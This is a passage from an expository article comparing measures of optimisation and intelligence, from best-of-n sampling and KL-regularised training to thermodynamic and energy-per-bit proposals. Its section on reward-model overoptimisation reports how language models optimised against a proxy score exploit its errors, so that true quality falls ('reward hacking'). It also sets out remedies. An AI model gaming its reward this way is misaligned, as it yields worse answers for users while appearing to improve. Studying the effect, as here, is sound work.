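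The gaps between the columns hardly change once n is large, so any column can be used to compare 1,000 drafts with 60,000. This no longer holds when answers can tie. If a model can only say "yes" or "no", with equal probability, the best of 16 drafts is almost certainly the better reply. The KL divergence and the optimisation power are then both about 1 bit, and more drafts add almost nothing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula for D is in general only an upper limit, and includes a case where the true divergence levels off at 1 bit. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also finds that the formula for continuous outputs is an upper limit when outputs are discrete.

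### Training with a penalty for change

Best-of-n leaves the model as it was. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To stop the model from drifting too far, engineers often subtract a penalty, and the algorithm then tries to maximise

average reward − λ × D(new model ‖ base model).

This is KL-regularised reinforcement learning, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times e^(reward/λ). Like the distribution behind the D(q‖p) version of Garrabrant's score, it has Boltzmann's form and reaches its average reward with the smallest possible divergence from the base model.

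Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived an exact formula for the ideal solution:

gain in average reward = λ × [D(new ‖ base) + D(base ‖ new)].

Suppose the yes-or-no model earns a reward of 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With λ = 0.455, the ideal new model says "yes" 90% of the time, so the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The two divergences are 0.368 and 0.511 nats, and 0.455 times their sum is 0.4, which equals the increase in average reward. This has the form of an accounting identity, but it holds only for a perfectly trained model, and the engineer sets the conversion rate from nats to reward by choosing λ.

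Earlier work found that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence D. If the base model's rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the formula from Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives a gain of exactly σ√(2D), with D in nats, so the square-root rule holds. It fails for other distributions, such as the yes-or-no model's, where the reward cannot go above 1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they say it disproves the square-root scaling.

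If rewards are normally distributed, the best of 16 drafts scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, with a divergence of 2.65 bits from the baseline. No method could average more than 1.92 standard deviations above the mean with that divergence. An ideally trained model could match the best of 16 with 2.25 bits.

Best-of-n also comes close to the ideal in experiments. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence from 10,000 base-model answers per prompt, for one safety task and one summarisation task. Best-of-n stayed close to this limit for n up to 10,000. Two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it even after a long search for good settings. The models had about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest systems. A variant of best-of-n that chooses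 among the answers with some randomness can approximate the ideal distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the variant's divergence from that distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

All these gains are in the reward model's score, which only predicts what people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when that prediction is imperfect. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning,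 and recorded both the proxy's score and the true reward.

The proxy's score kept rising, but the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and α and β as constants fitted separately for each method, the true reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The first formula implies that the true reward returns to its starting level at four times the divergence at which it peaks. If 100 drafts gave the best result, about five million would undo all the benefit. For reinforcement learning, the divergence multiple is about 7.4 instead of four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, a kind of test that few measures discussed so far have passed.

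They explain the two terms differently. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves with equal spread. Selecting for a high score then selects equally for reward and noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, half a point of true reward. This slows progress but never reverses it. They attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers are long enough.

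Neither KL divergence nor optimisation power reveals this fall if the proxy supplies the ranking. The draft that the proxy ranks best of 60,000 scores 16.71 bits whether people would like or dislike it. An analyst who ranked the drafts by true reward would see the score drop.

### Bits spent and bits needed

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar gains. In best-of-n, the divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of drafts. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the model produced by the previous step. They concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise says that PPO, a reinforcement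 learning algorithm, produces much more divergence than best-of-n.

If the base model begins one answer in a thousand with "Certainly", and training makes it begin every answer that way, the new model diverges from the base model by about 10 bits, even though its answers may be no better. A small change to a few important words could improve the answers much more with far less divergence.

Gao and colleagues also suggested measuring the amount of optimisation by the proxy's score. The two methods look much more alike on that scale, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher true reward. A further correction, based on Garrabrant's score, is to count only the least divergence that could have produced the same gain. If rewards follow a bell curve, any method that raises the average by one standard deviation would score 0.72 bits, even if its actual divergence was 50 bits. The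 estimates of Monteiro Paes and colleagues make this calculation practical because they need only samples from the base model. The calculation should use the true reward if possible, since otherwise it will still count gains that an over-optimised model made by exploiting errors in the proxy.

Even within one method, the same divergence can have different effects. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) examined a kind of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of penalising distance from the base model. Models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediate collapse, but a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at similar KL values.

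### How much selection is safe?

True reward rises and then falls in more than one set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true reward, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these judgements with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which further selection distorts the output without increasing true reward.

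Several remedies reduce the weight of answers on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL divergence when an answer becomes many times more likely than before. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a predictor to match the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowers the scores of answers whose features it predicts poorly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the cautious version kept improving.

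Whether best-of-n is suboptimal depends partly on how one measures the reward model's error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that doubling every reward changes the squared error but not which draft wins. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel likewise required that such rescaling not affect measures of optimisation. Under a more suitable measure of error, best-of-n is optimal with a well-chosen n, and a regularised version does not get worse as n grows.

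It would help to know the right amount of selection in advance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit that depends on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

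where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. All other answers look average, so a selector can do no better than choose the best of the relevant ones among those 2M.

This is a limit on how much useful steering a given amount of information allows, and unlike the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, it includes a goal. It also suggests how to set the budget. If every answer is relevant, 1,000 comparisons justify roughly 10 bits of divergence and a million justify roughly 20, with each doubling of the data adding about 1 bit.

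To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true reward and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They measured the highest true reward that best-of-n achieved with each proxy, for n up to 8,192. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 57% for M. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies. They found the best n for each proxy by looking at the true reward, so the experiment tests how the peak grows with data, but not whether the formula predicts the n at which it occurs.

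The proof also assumes that comparing two answers gives the selector no information about a third. Real reward models are useful because they generalise. For example, a model that has learned to recognise rudeness can give a low score to a rude reply it has never seen. The proof therefore establishes the limit only for a simplified selection problem, though the limit also fits the data from real reward models.

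### Rare-valid lift

The measures above compare a model with its own base. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026), a June preprint, proposes a scale for comparing language models with people, simple controllers and Maxwell's demon. It defines intelligence as raising the probability of valid outcomes that are rare under a passive baseline. Validity depends on the field. For example, a sentence might have to be coherent and a program might have to pass its tests. This requirement is meant to stop a random text generator from scoring well just by producing improbable strings.

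If V is a set of rare, valid outcomes, P₀ is the baseline and P is the distribution with the system at work, then

rare-valid lift = (P(V) − P₀(V)) / P₀(V).

Suppose a base model solves a type of puzzle once in 1,000 attempts and a trained model solves it once in four. The trained model's success probability is 250 times the base model's, so the lift, which is this ratio minus one, is 249. Taking log₂(lift + 1) gives 7.97 bits.

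This logarithm connects the measure to optimisation power. If V contains every outcome at least as good as some threshold outcome, a system that always reaches V scores exactly that outcome's optimisation power. A system that reaches V with probability q scores log₂(1/q) bits less. Dembski and Marks's active information uses the same arithmetic, so the objections to their baseline apply here too.

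Chattopadhyay shows that lift requires a minimum KL divergence from the baseline. For the puzzle-solver it is only 1.68 bits, much less than 7.97, because the trained model still fails three times out of four. His main theorem concerns a system's internal simulation of the world. He defines fidelity as the share of the rare-valid set, weighted by baseline probability, that the simulation correctly identifies. If the system can multiply the probability of identified outcomes by at most α, and cannot raise the probability of the others at all, then

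lift ≤ (α − 1) × fidelity.

With α = 1,000 and a fidelity of 20%, the lift is at most about 200. A second theorem, nearly the converse of the first, shows that a system with high fidelity and an effective way to act can get close to the maximum.

The theorem is too weak to support Chattopadhyay's interpretation that high intelligence requires a system to simulate a world that contains itself. It assumes that a system cannot make an outcome more likely without identifying it. A spring that always returns a dial to zero is a counterexample, because it makes zero far more likely without simulating anything. The proof also doesn't use the fact that the simulation includes the system itself, so it would work equally well with a list of good outcomes in place of the simulation.

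The word "thermodynamic" fits the demon example best. Chattopadhyay considers an ideal demon that lowers a gas's entropy by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin. Without the demon, a fall that large has a probability of about 10⁻³¹⁴⁶, so the lift is about 10³¹⁴⁶, or 10,449 bits. Each bit corresponds to k ln 2 of physical entropy, not counting any entropy produced by measurement and erasure.

The number also depends heavily on the amount of gas. A demon that selects molecules moving faster than 597 metres per second scores about 31 bits with 100 molecules and about 7.6 × 10¹⁵ bits with a cubic millimetre of air. Chattopadhyay takes the logarithm twice to fit such numbers into one table.

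### Forty-nine bits for a human, forty-six for GPT-5

For text, Chattopadhyay starts from Louwerse's estimate that there are about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of 3 to 20 words. He guesses that 10 million of them are exemplary, meaning that they have literary force, originality or similar qualities, based on 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. If the baseline picks an interpretable sentence at random, it picks an exemplary one with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. He assumes that an expert human who sets out to write exemplary text always succeeds, which gives a lift of 5 × 10¹⁴, or 48.8 bits.

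OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 6.25 × 10¹³, or 45.8 bits. The 3-bit difference comes entirely from entropy rates, the average information per character once the preceding text is known. Chattopadhyay estimated 0.77 bits per character for 4,341 English texts from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books, and 0.74 for 197 long pieces of prose by GPT-5. Over a 100-character sentence, the difference of 0.03 adds up to 3 bits, so he takes GPT-5 to be one-eighth as likely as the expert to produce an exemplary sentence.

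The human score is calculated from the ratio of two set sizes, one taken from another source and the other guessed, without measuring any person's performance. Chattopadhyay tries values from 1 million to 100 million for the number of exemplary sentences, which moves the human score from 52.2 to 45.5 bits. That range is more than twice as wide as the gap between the human and GPT-5, although both scores would move together. Counting sentences in existing works also rewards copying. A program that prints random lines from the 2,000 great works would always hit the target and match the expert's 48.8 bits.

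The uniform baseline is also hard to interpret as passive, because nothing in nature produces all interpretable English sentences with equal probability. A generator that did so would already need a good knowledge of grammar and meaning, which the score does not count.

The weakest step is using the entropy rate as a stand-in for quality. Random letters and spaces have an entropy rate of 4.75 bits per character. By the same formula, they would be 2³⁹⁸ times as likely as the expert to form an exemplary sentence, which is impossible because the expert already succeeds with probability 1. A program that printed the same exemplary sentence forever would have an entropy rate of zero, so the formula would give it almost no chance of producing an exemplary sentence, even though it always does.

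Chattopadhyay warns that entropy and lift need not rise together. Raising a model's temperature makes its word choices more random, which can add entropy while making the text incoherent. He predicts that lift will be highest at some middle temperature, but the correction he applies to GPT-5 would keep raising estimated lift as randomness increased. He describes the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate and sets an unknown error term to zero. An error of 3 bits in that term would be enough to close the gap.

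The difference in entropy rates between these two collections is probably real, at about five times its standard error. But entropy rates vary much more than this within each collection, with standard deviations of 0.08 bits per character for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Gutenberg. If the rates in each collection follow a bell curve, a random GPT-5 piece has a higher entropy rate than a random Gutenberg text about four times in ten. The collections also differ in age and in how their texts were written, since GPT-5 wrote each piece by responding to repeated requests to continue a story.

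The size of the gap also depends on the chosen length. It would be 6 bits at 200 characters and 4,500 bits over a whole piece of 150,000 characters. The calculation does not test the quality of GPT-5's sentences or an expert's, so it cannot show whether GPT-5 writes as well as an expert or worse.

The failure of this estimate does not necessarily invalidate the definition of lift. Chattopadhyay describes better ways to apply the definition, using a trained classifier to judge validity or, for programs and proofs, automatic tests. A researcher could then count how often the baseline and the system produce valid answers.

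### Random text, the base model or a person

Suppose 10 million strings of 100 characters, each a letter or a space, would answer some request well. Random typing would produce one of them with probability 2⁻⁴⁵². A base model might succeed once in 1,000 attempts, and a competent person half the time.

| Baseline | System that always succeeds | System that succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters and spaces | 452 bits | 451 bits |
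| Base model | 10 bits | 9 bits |
| Competent person | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Changing the baseline changes both systems' scores by a large amount but leaves the difference between the scores at 1 bit. The difference does not grow as it did in the car park example, because the target is fixed. The comparison between two systems therefore depends only on their success rates, which can be reported without a baseline. The 3-bit difference between the human and GPT-5 would have been the same if Chattopadhyay had started from a baseline of random letters.

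The cancellation works only while the target stays fixed. Chattopadhyay's full definition picks the target from outcomes that are rare under the baseline, so a different baseline can change what counts as success. For example, a competent sentence is rare among random strings but common in a base model's output, so it could count as success only under the random baseline.

KL divergence can even reverse the ordering given by lift. The lower a text source's entropy rate, the further it is from random letters. By Chattopadhyay's figures, GPT-5's prose is about 401 bits per 100 characters from random typing, and the Gutenberg prose is about 398. GPT-5's entropy rate is about 0.03 bits per character lower, which reduces its lift but puts it further from the baseline.

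Random text is a poor baseline for most purposes because nearly all the bits reflect knowledge of spelling and grammar. The base model is a better baseline for an engineer who wants to know what training or selection added, and it is easy to sample from. However, bits measured this way can't be used to rank finished models, because the models may start from different levels of ability. Training that raises one model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 scores about 9 bits, while training that raises another's from 1 in 2 to certainty scores only 1 bit, even though the second model ends up better. Gao and colleagues saw a mild version of this when a 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but performed better overall.

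A competent person is the natural baseline for asking whether a system can do things that people cannot. Nobody can write down a person's probabilities for every possible answer, so a researcher cannot calculate a full KL divergence but can measure how often people succeed. If every attempt fails, this gives only a minimum score, as with the tidying robot. The result also depends on which people make the attempts, how long they have and whether they may use a computer.

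## Directed change per unit of energy

More time or a faster computer can make up for a lack of skill, so a high score may come from large resources rather than a capable system. Yudkowsky therefore separated intelligence from optimisation power. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a later introduction to his post of 28 October 2008, summarises his measure of intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, or by the optimisation that earlier went into building the system. Natural selection was one reason for the division. It produced eyes and wings, but Yudkowsky thought that human engineers with the same budget of 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would have made far better products.

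In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, he conceded that the division was "handwaving". He compared a mind that scores 40 bits with a trillion operations to one that scores 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, yet he suspected that the second was better designed, and a comparison with blind search shows why. If a random try takes one operation, a trillion tries would give about 40 bits, so the first mind has done no better than blind search. Two trillion tries would give only about 41 bits. Reaching 80 bits blindly would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ tries, some 600 billion times as many operations as the second mind used. Bits grow with the logarithm of the number of tries, so a blind searcher's bits per operation fall the longer it runs.

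The ratio can also be very high for trivial tasks. A commenter compared two tasks that each output 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same. In the second, they must form a pleasant song when played as a sound file. Only two strings meet the first condition, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, and a loop of a few instructions can print such a string at roughly one bit per operation. Many more strings are pleasant songs, so composing one scores fewer bits, yet it takes far more computation. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because the person has already done the work of inventing the loop. Dividing by earlier optimisation would include that work, but would require measuring it.

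The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a production function, which gives the output for each combination of inputs. Yudkowsky answered that the inputs and outputs of thinking are mostly not interchangeable. For instance, two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Market prices would supply a common unit, but somebody has to set them, and they don't help measure how intelligent the whole economy is. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. The minds with 40 and 80 bits then stay unranked until someone finds out how each would do with the other's resources.

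### A match and a forest

Energy is an obvious candidate for a common resource, since every physical system uses it. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, uses energy to measure the achievement itself, in a ratio of joules to information.

The joules come from a comparison. Fagan adds up the free energy, in a generalised sense, that dissipates in an agent's surroundings over a chosen period, counting only places that the agent's influence could have reached. He then imagines the same surroundings with a passive agent, one that sends nothing across its boundary, and subtracts the dissipation in that case. The difference is the agent's causal footprint, which works out as

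footprint = W − ΔA,

where W is the work the agent puts into its surroundings and ΔA is the change it causes in their free energy. The passive case does the job of a baseline. Someone who merely watches an avalanche gets no credit for it, because the avalanche happens in both cases.

Fagan defines intelligence as the footprint divided by the information, in nats, that the agent irreversibly processes, for example by erasing a memory.

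A match that burns down a forest scores high. Dry wood releases about 18 million joules per kilogram. If someone drops a lit match into a stove with 10 kilograms of wood, the footprint is about 1.8 × 10⁸ joules. If the same person, after the same amount of thought, drops it in a forest and 1,000 tonnes burn, the footprint is 1.8 × 10¹³ joules, and the score is 100,000 times higher. Fagan intends small actions with large consequences to count, and gives the example of introducing a catalyst that starts a reaction.

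The formula has stranger consequences, because it counts free energy lost, not free energy stored. If a person pushes a boulder uphill without friction, the work W is stored in the boulder as ΔA, and the footprint is zero. Letting the boulder roll back down gives a positive footprint. A firefighter who puts out the forest fire early has a large negative footprint, since more wood would have burned otherwise. The footprint also depends on the period considered. Over a few centuries, the difference between the burnt forest and the untouched one shrinks, because most of the wood would have rotted anyway and released much the same energy.

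Because people often care only about influence that serves some purpose, Fagan adds a projection, which extracts the part of the footprint relevant to a goal. He divides that part by the nats to get a second, goal-directed measure. With a campfire, the projection might keep only the heat that reaches the water if the goal is to boil a kettle, but it would keep the whole fire if the goal is arson.

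This makes three assumptions. The first is that the analyst supplies the goal, as with every measure that needs a ranking of outcomes. The second is that the footprint divides into relevant and irrelevant parts. A mathematical projection can keep or discard a component but cannot reverse its sign, so it cannot be used to credit the firefighter for the wood that didn't burn. The third is that success grows with the number of joules. This is reasonable for a kettle but not for chess, where a winning move and a losing move may each shift a piece by the same few centimetres.

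Fagan also proposes finding the agent's boundary by looking for the smallest one that gives the highest efficiency. This seems to bring back the question of credit from the two-button case. An automatic lighter that starts the fire has the same footprint as the person who set its timer but processes far less information, so a search for the highest work per nat would tend to favour the lighter. Fagan also requires the boundary to score well on work per nat of *preserved* information. He calls this measure "consciousness" but says he does not mean experience. Without a worked case, it is hard to tell whether this requirement would exclude the lighter.

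The paper is a preprint with a very broad scope, and it also attempts to derive Einstein's equations of gravity from the same principles. It introduces the intelligence ratio but does not measure it for any real agent, and it describes its biological examples as illustrative.

### Learning and control in bits per joule

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) propose two ratios with energy in the denominator, one for what an agent learns and one for what it can control. They say that neither gives a universal score.

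For learning, they let Z stand for the features of the environment that the agent could learn, and W(before) and W(after) for the agent's internal state at the start and end. The amount learned is the mutual information between W(after) and Z, given W(before). They call this "epiplexity" and divide it by the energy used. Suppose a robot enters a maze that has one of eight equally likely layouts, uses 60 joules, and comes out knowing the layout. It has learned 3 bits, or 0.05 bits per joule.

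This ratio has a physical upper limit if the agent works in repeated cycles. According to a result from the thermodynamics of learning, the information a learner takes in from its data is at most the total entropy it produces divided by k ln 2. The learner also can't know more about the maze than its data contain, because processing never adds information about a source. So if the learner's own entropy is the same at the start and end of each cycle, it can learn at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule of heat, which is 3.5 × 10²⁰ at room temperature.

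The condition about cycles is essential because without it, bits per joule can have no upper limit. An agent that starts with a blank memory can copy n bits into it reversibly, releasing arbitrarily little heat. Takahashi and Hayashi prove this to show that the accounting is wrong when its boundary excludes the preparation of the blank memory. They also point out that the heat approaches zero only if the copying is extremely slow, so they recommend reporting bits per second as well.

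Their measure of control uses *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes a set time later:

empowerment = the maximum of I(actions; later observation) over all ways of choosing the actions.

A remote control whose eight buttons reliably select eight different channels gives its user 3 bits. If two of the buttons select the same channel, the figure drops to 2.81 bits. If the battery is flat, it drops to zero.

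Dividing empowerment by energy requires care when some actions use no energy. Suppose flipping a switch takes 1 joule and leaving it alone takes none. An agent that flips it half the time conveys 1 bit for an average of 0.5 joules, or 2 bits per joule. If it flips the switch only once in 100 opportunities, it conveys 0.081 bits for 0.01 joules, or 8.1 bits per joule. At once in a million, the ratio is about 21 bits per joule, and it keeps rising without limit as flips become rarer. Takahashi and Hayashi avoid this by counting all the energy the agent uses, including what it draws while idle. If the agent also needs 1 joule per opportunity to stay on, it can convey at most 0.69 bits per joule, which it does by flipping the switch about 38% of the time.

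Empowerment measures the options an agent has, regardless of which one it chooses or whether the choice is good. A person with one button that produces the best possible world and another that produces a taco has 1 bit of empowerment before pressing either, the same as a person with a lamp switch. Takahashi and Hayashi treat empowerment as a property of the agent's body and situation rather than its decisions. They also suggest a Landauer-scale ceiling for control, but as a benchmark rather than a theorem.

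"Thermodynamic Analogies for Measuring Directed Change" works through one example with real language models, the Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Nobody can specify Z for ordinary text, so the example uses compression instead. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, the larger model needs 2.98 bits per token and the smaller one 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the larger model would save about 4.5 × 10⁸ bits. Training it took an estimated 7.3 × 10⁹ joules, compared with 2.9 × 10⁹ for the smaller one, so the saving is about 0.1 bits per extra joule of training energy.

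The test scores in this calculation were measured, but the energies were derived from an assumed efficiency of 2.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations per joule. The billion tokens are also a free choice, and with a trillion the same models would score 100 bits per joule. With more than about 3.5 × 10³⁰ tokens, the figure would exceed the supposed ceiling without breaking any physical law, because bits saved on test text are not the same quantity as information learned. Takahashi and Hayashi, whose paper is also a preprint, accept that the figure depends on conventions and present it as an example of how to report such a figure.

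### Watts per intelligence

*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides a system's power by an intelligence score I, so a lower value is better. The score is a weighted sum of the system's performance on a set of tasks, with performance on each task rated from 0 to 1.

Taken alone, the ratio favours systems that do almost nothing. A model that scores 90% on a multiple-choice test while drawing 700 watts uses 778 watts per unit of intelligence. A chip that draws one milliwatt and guesses at random among four options scores 25%, so it uses only 0.004 watts per unit. The ratio makes sense only for comparing systems with similar scores. Yudkowsky had the same problem with his two minds.

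Perrier derives a physical minimum for the ratio:

watts per intelligence ≥ F × kT ln 2 / (α × τ).

Here τ is the duration and F is the ratio of the hardware's energy use to Landauer's minimum. α comes from the assumption that intelligence is at most α times the number of irreversible operations. Perrier defends this assumption by arguing that planning requires an agent to merge possible histories and overwrite memories.

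That is true of ordinary computers but not of computation in general. Charles Bennett showed that a machine can keep a record of its steps, copy out the answer and then run backwards to clear the record. The number of unavoidable erasures then need not grow with the length of the computation, so a hard question may require no more erasures than an easy one. No fixed α covers every such machine, and Perrier gives no value for α even for existing machines. He acknowledges that the link between intelligence and irreversibility is an assumption whose scope is unclear. Another theorem in the paper is less secure still, because it limits intelligence per watt by the sum of a rate per second and a pure number, so whether the inequality holds would depend on the choice of units.

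The sequel, Perrier (2026), in *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II*, compares systems only at equal intelligence scores, which removes the problem of the guessing chip. It concerns "algorithmic catalysts", reusable structures that reduce the number of irreversible operations for a whole class of tasks, as an enzyme speeds up a type of reaction without being used up. Perrier proves a limit on the benefit:

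log₂(speed-up) ≤ bits of information the structure contains about the class of tasks, plus a constant.

A thousandfold speed-up therefore needs about 10 bits, apart from the constant. The proof assumes that solving a task means searching through programs, and that the search time doubles for each bit of the right program that the system doesn't already know. In that setting, the result limits how much a given amount of information can speed up the search, and it resembles Ashby's law.

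Encoding the information also takes energy, so a catalyst has to be used often enough to save at least that much. If training a model takes 7.3 × 10⁹ joules and each answer then saves 1 joule compared with the old method, the savings equal the training energy after 7.3 billion answers. A cache of stored answers doesn't qualify as a catalyst, however much energy it saves, because it doesn't help with new questions.

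The first part appeared in the proceedings of the AGI 2025 conference. It reports no measurements and leaves tests on different kinds of hardware to a planned third part. The second part is a preprint from April 2026 that illustrates its theory on a class of logic problems.

### Which information is worth having

Besides stored answers, a measure might need to exclude information that doesn't help with the task. Suppose the maze's walls can also be any of eight colours. A robot that remembers both layout and colour has learned 6 bits, and its bits per joule may double, though it is no better at getting out. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend leaving out differences that an agent could never observe, but this would not exclude the colour if the robot has a camera.

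Physics provides a partial reason to discard such information. Still, Sivak and colleagues considered a system in a heat bath that responds to a changing signal, in *The thermodynamics of prediction* (2012), published in the journal *Physical Review Letters*. The system's memory is the mutual information between its state and the signal's present value. Its predictive power is the mutual information between the same state and the signal's next value. Averaged over many runs, and with information in nats,

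dissipated work ≥ kT × (memory − predictive power),

added up over all the steps. The difference in brackets is information about the past that says nothing about what comes next, which Still and colleagues call "nostalgia".

Suppose the signal is on or off each minute, and the system's state always matches it, so its memory is 1 bit. If a fair coin toss sets the signal each minute, the memory carries no information about the next value, and the system must dissipate at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per minute at 300 kelvin. If the signal stays the same nine times out of ten, the memory carries 0.53 bits about the next value, and the minimum falls to 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the signal never changes, or alternates regularly, the minimum is zero.

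Actual dissipation can be higher. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, found in simple theoretical models that non-predictive information accounts for all the dissipation when the signal changes very slowly, but not always when it changes faster.

*On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) concludes that any sufficiently efficient system must contain a compressed, predictive model of its environment. This holds only for systems that have to keep track of the signal for some reason other than efficiency. A brick that doesn't respond to the signal has no memory and therefore no nostalgia, so the inequality allows its dissipation to be zero.

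Predictive information can also be useless. A robot might learn to predict the flicker of a faulty lamp in the maze perfectly and satisfy the inequality without wasting energy. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) summarises a stricter criterion that Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed in 2018. It counts only *semantic information*, the part of a system's information about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. A bacterium's information about where the sugar is would count if scrambling it made the bacterium starve.

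Under this criterion, the goal is survival, so an analyst doesn't have to choose one. The criterion suits bacteria better than machines. A chess program, for example, can continue to exist without any information about chess, unless its owners delete programs that lose.

Djordjevic extends the idea to goals that people set. He counts the mutual information between a system's internal state and those future features of the world that matter for survival or for a stated goal, beyond what the system's raw observations already reveal. The "raw observations" must mean those of the current episode. A learner that follows fixed rules has an internal state completely determined by everything it has ever observed, so if its whole past counted, it would have no useful information at all. His efficiency measure is

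efficiency = kT ln 2 × (useful bits gained) / (work dissipated),

so a learner that dissipated exactly Landauer's minimum for each useful bit would score 1.

He illustrates it with three imaginary agents. In each of eight training episodes, an agent sees two random bits. The first determines which action is right, and the second is irrelevant. One agent learns the rule and stores only the first bit. Another memorises the right action for each of the four combinations, so it stores both bits. The third stores only the irrelevant bit.

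| Agent | Bits stored | Useful bits | Bits erased in training | Efficiency | Accuracy in training | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule learner | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.0625 | 100% | 100% |
| Lookup table | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.0417 | 100% | 54% |
| Noise memoriser | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

The last column comes from 1,000 simulated environments with up to four irrelevant bits, where an agent had to reach a threshold of 0.8 to succeed. The useful-bit counts follow from the definition. They distinguish the noise memoriser from the rule learner, although both store the same amount and use the same energy. But useful bits alone don't separate the rule learner from the lookup table, since each has one useful bit.

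The efficiency column separates the two agents only because Djordjevic assumes different erasure counts for them. He assumes two erasures per episode for the rule learner's one-bit memory and three for the lookup table's four entries, which gives efficiencies of 1/16 and 1/24 over eight training episodes. If the table also needed two erasures per episode, both efficiencies would be 1/16. Doubling the number of training episodes to 16 would halve every efficiency. The test in new settings, which doesn't involve energy, is better evidence that the rule learner has something the lookup table lacks.

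Djordjevic says that the goal is a parameter of his framework and does not come from physics. It has the same role as the validity test in rare-valid lift. He also says that his ratio measures learning. A finished language model that answers a million questions without updating its weights gains no useful bits, so its efficiency during that time is zero, even if its answers help people. He would use separate measures for what such a system already knows and how widely it succeeds.

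The paper names no journal or conference and reports no results on real systems, but it proposes tests that could count against it. For example, within one type of task and hardware, useful information should be a better predictor than size or energy use of how well a system adapts to new conditions.

### How far computers are from the limit

All of these proposals use Landauer's bound as a reference point, so it matters how close real machines come to it. Takahashi and Hayashi's figure of 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, a working assumption rather than a measurement, gives a rough estimate of 4 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation.

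The table applies this figure to a model with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, at 300 kelvin. The first row assumes that an operation erases 16 bits. The second uses the common rule of thumb that a model performs about two operations per parameter to produce a token. Its minimum is the energy needed to erase one choice from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is 15.6 bits. The third compares the estimated training energy of the larger Pythia model with the minimum energy needed to set every bit of its weights.

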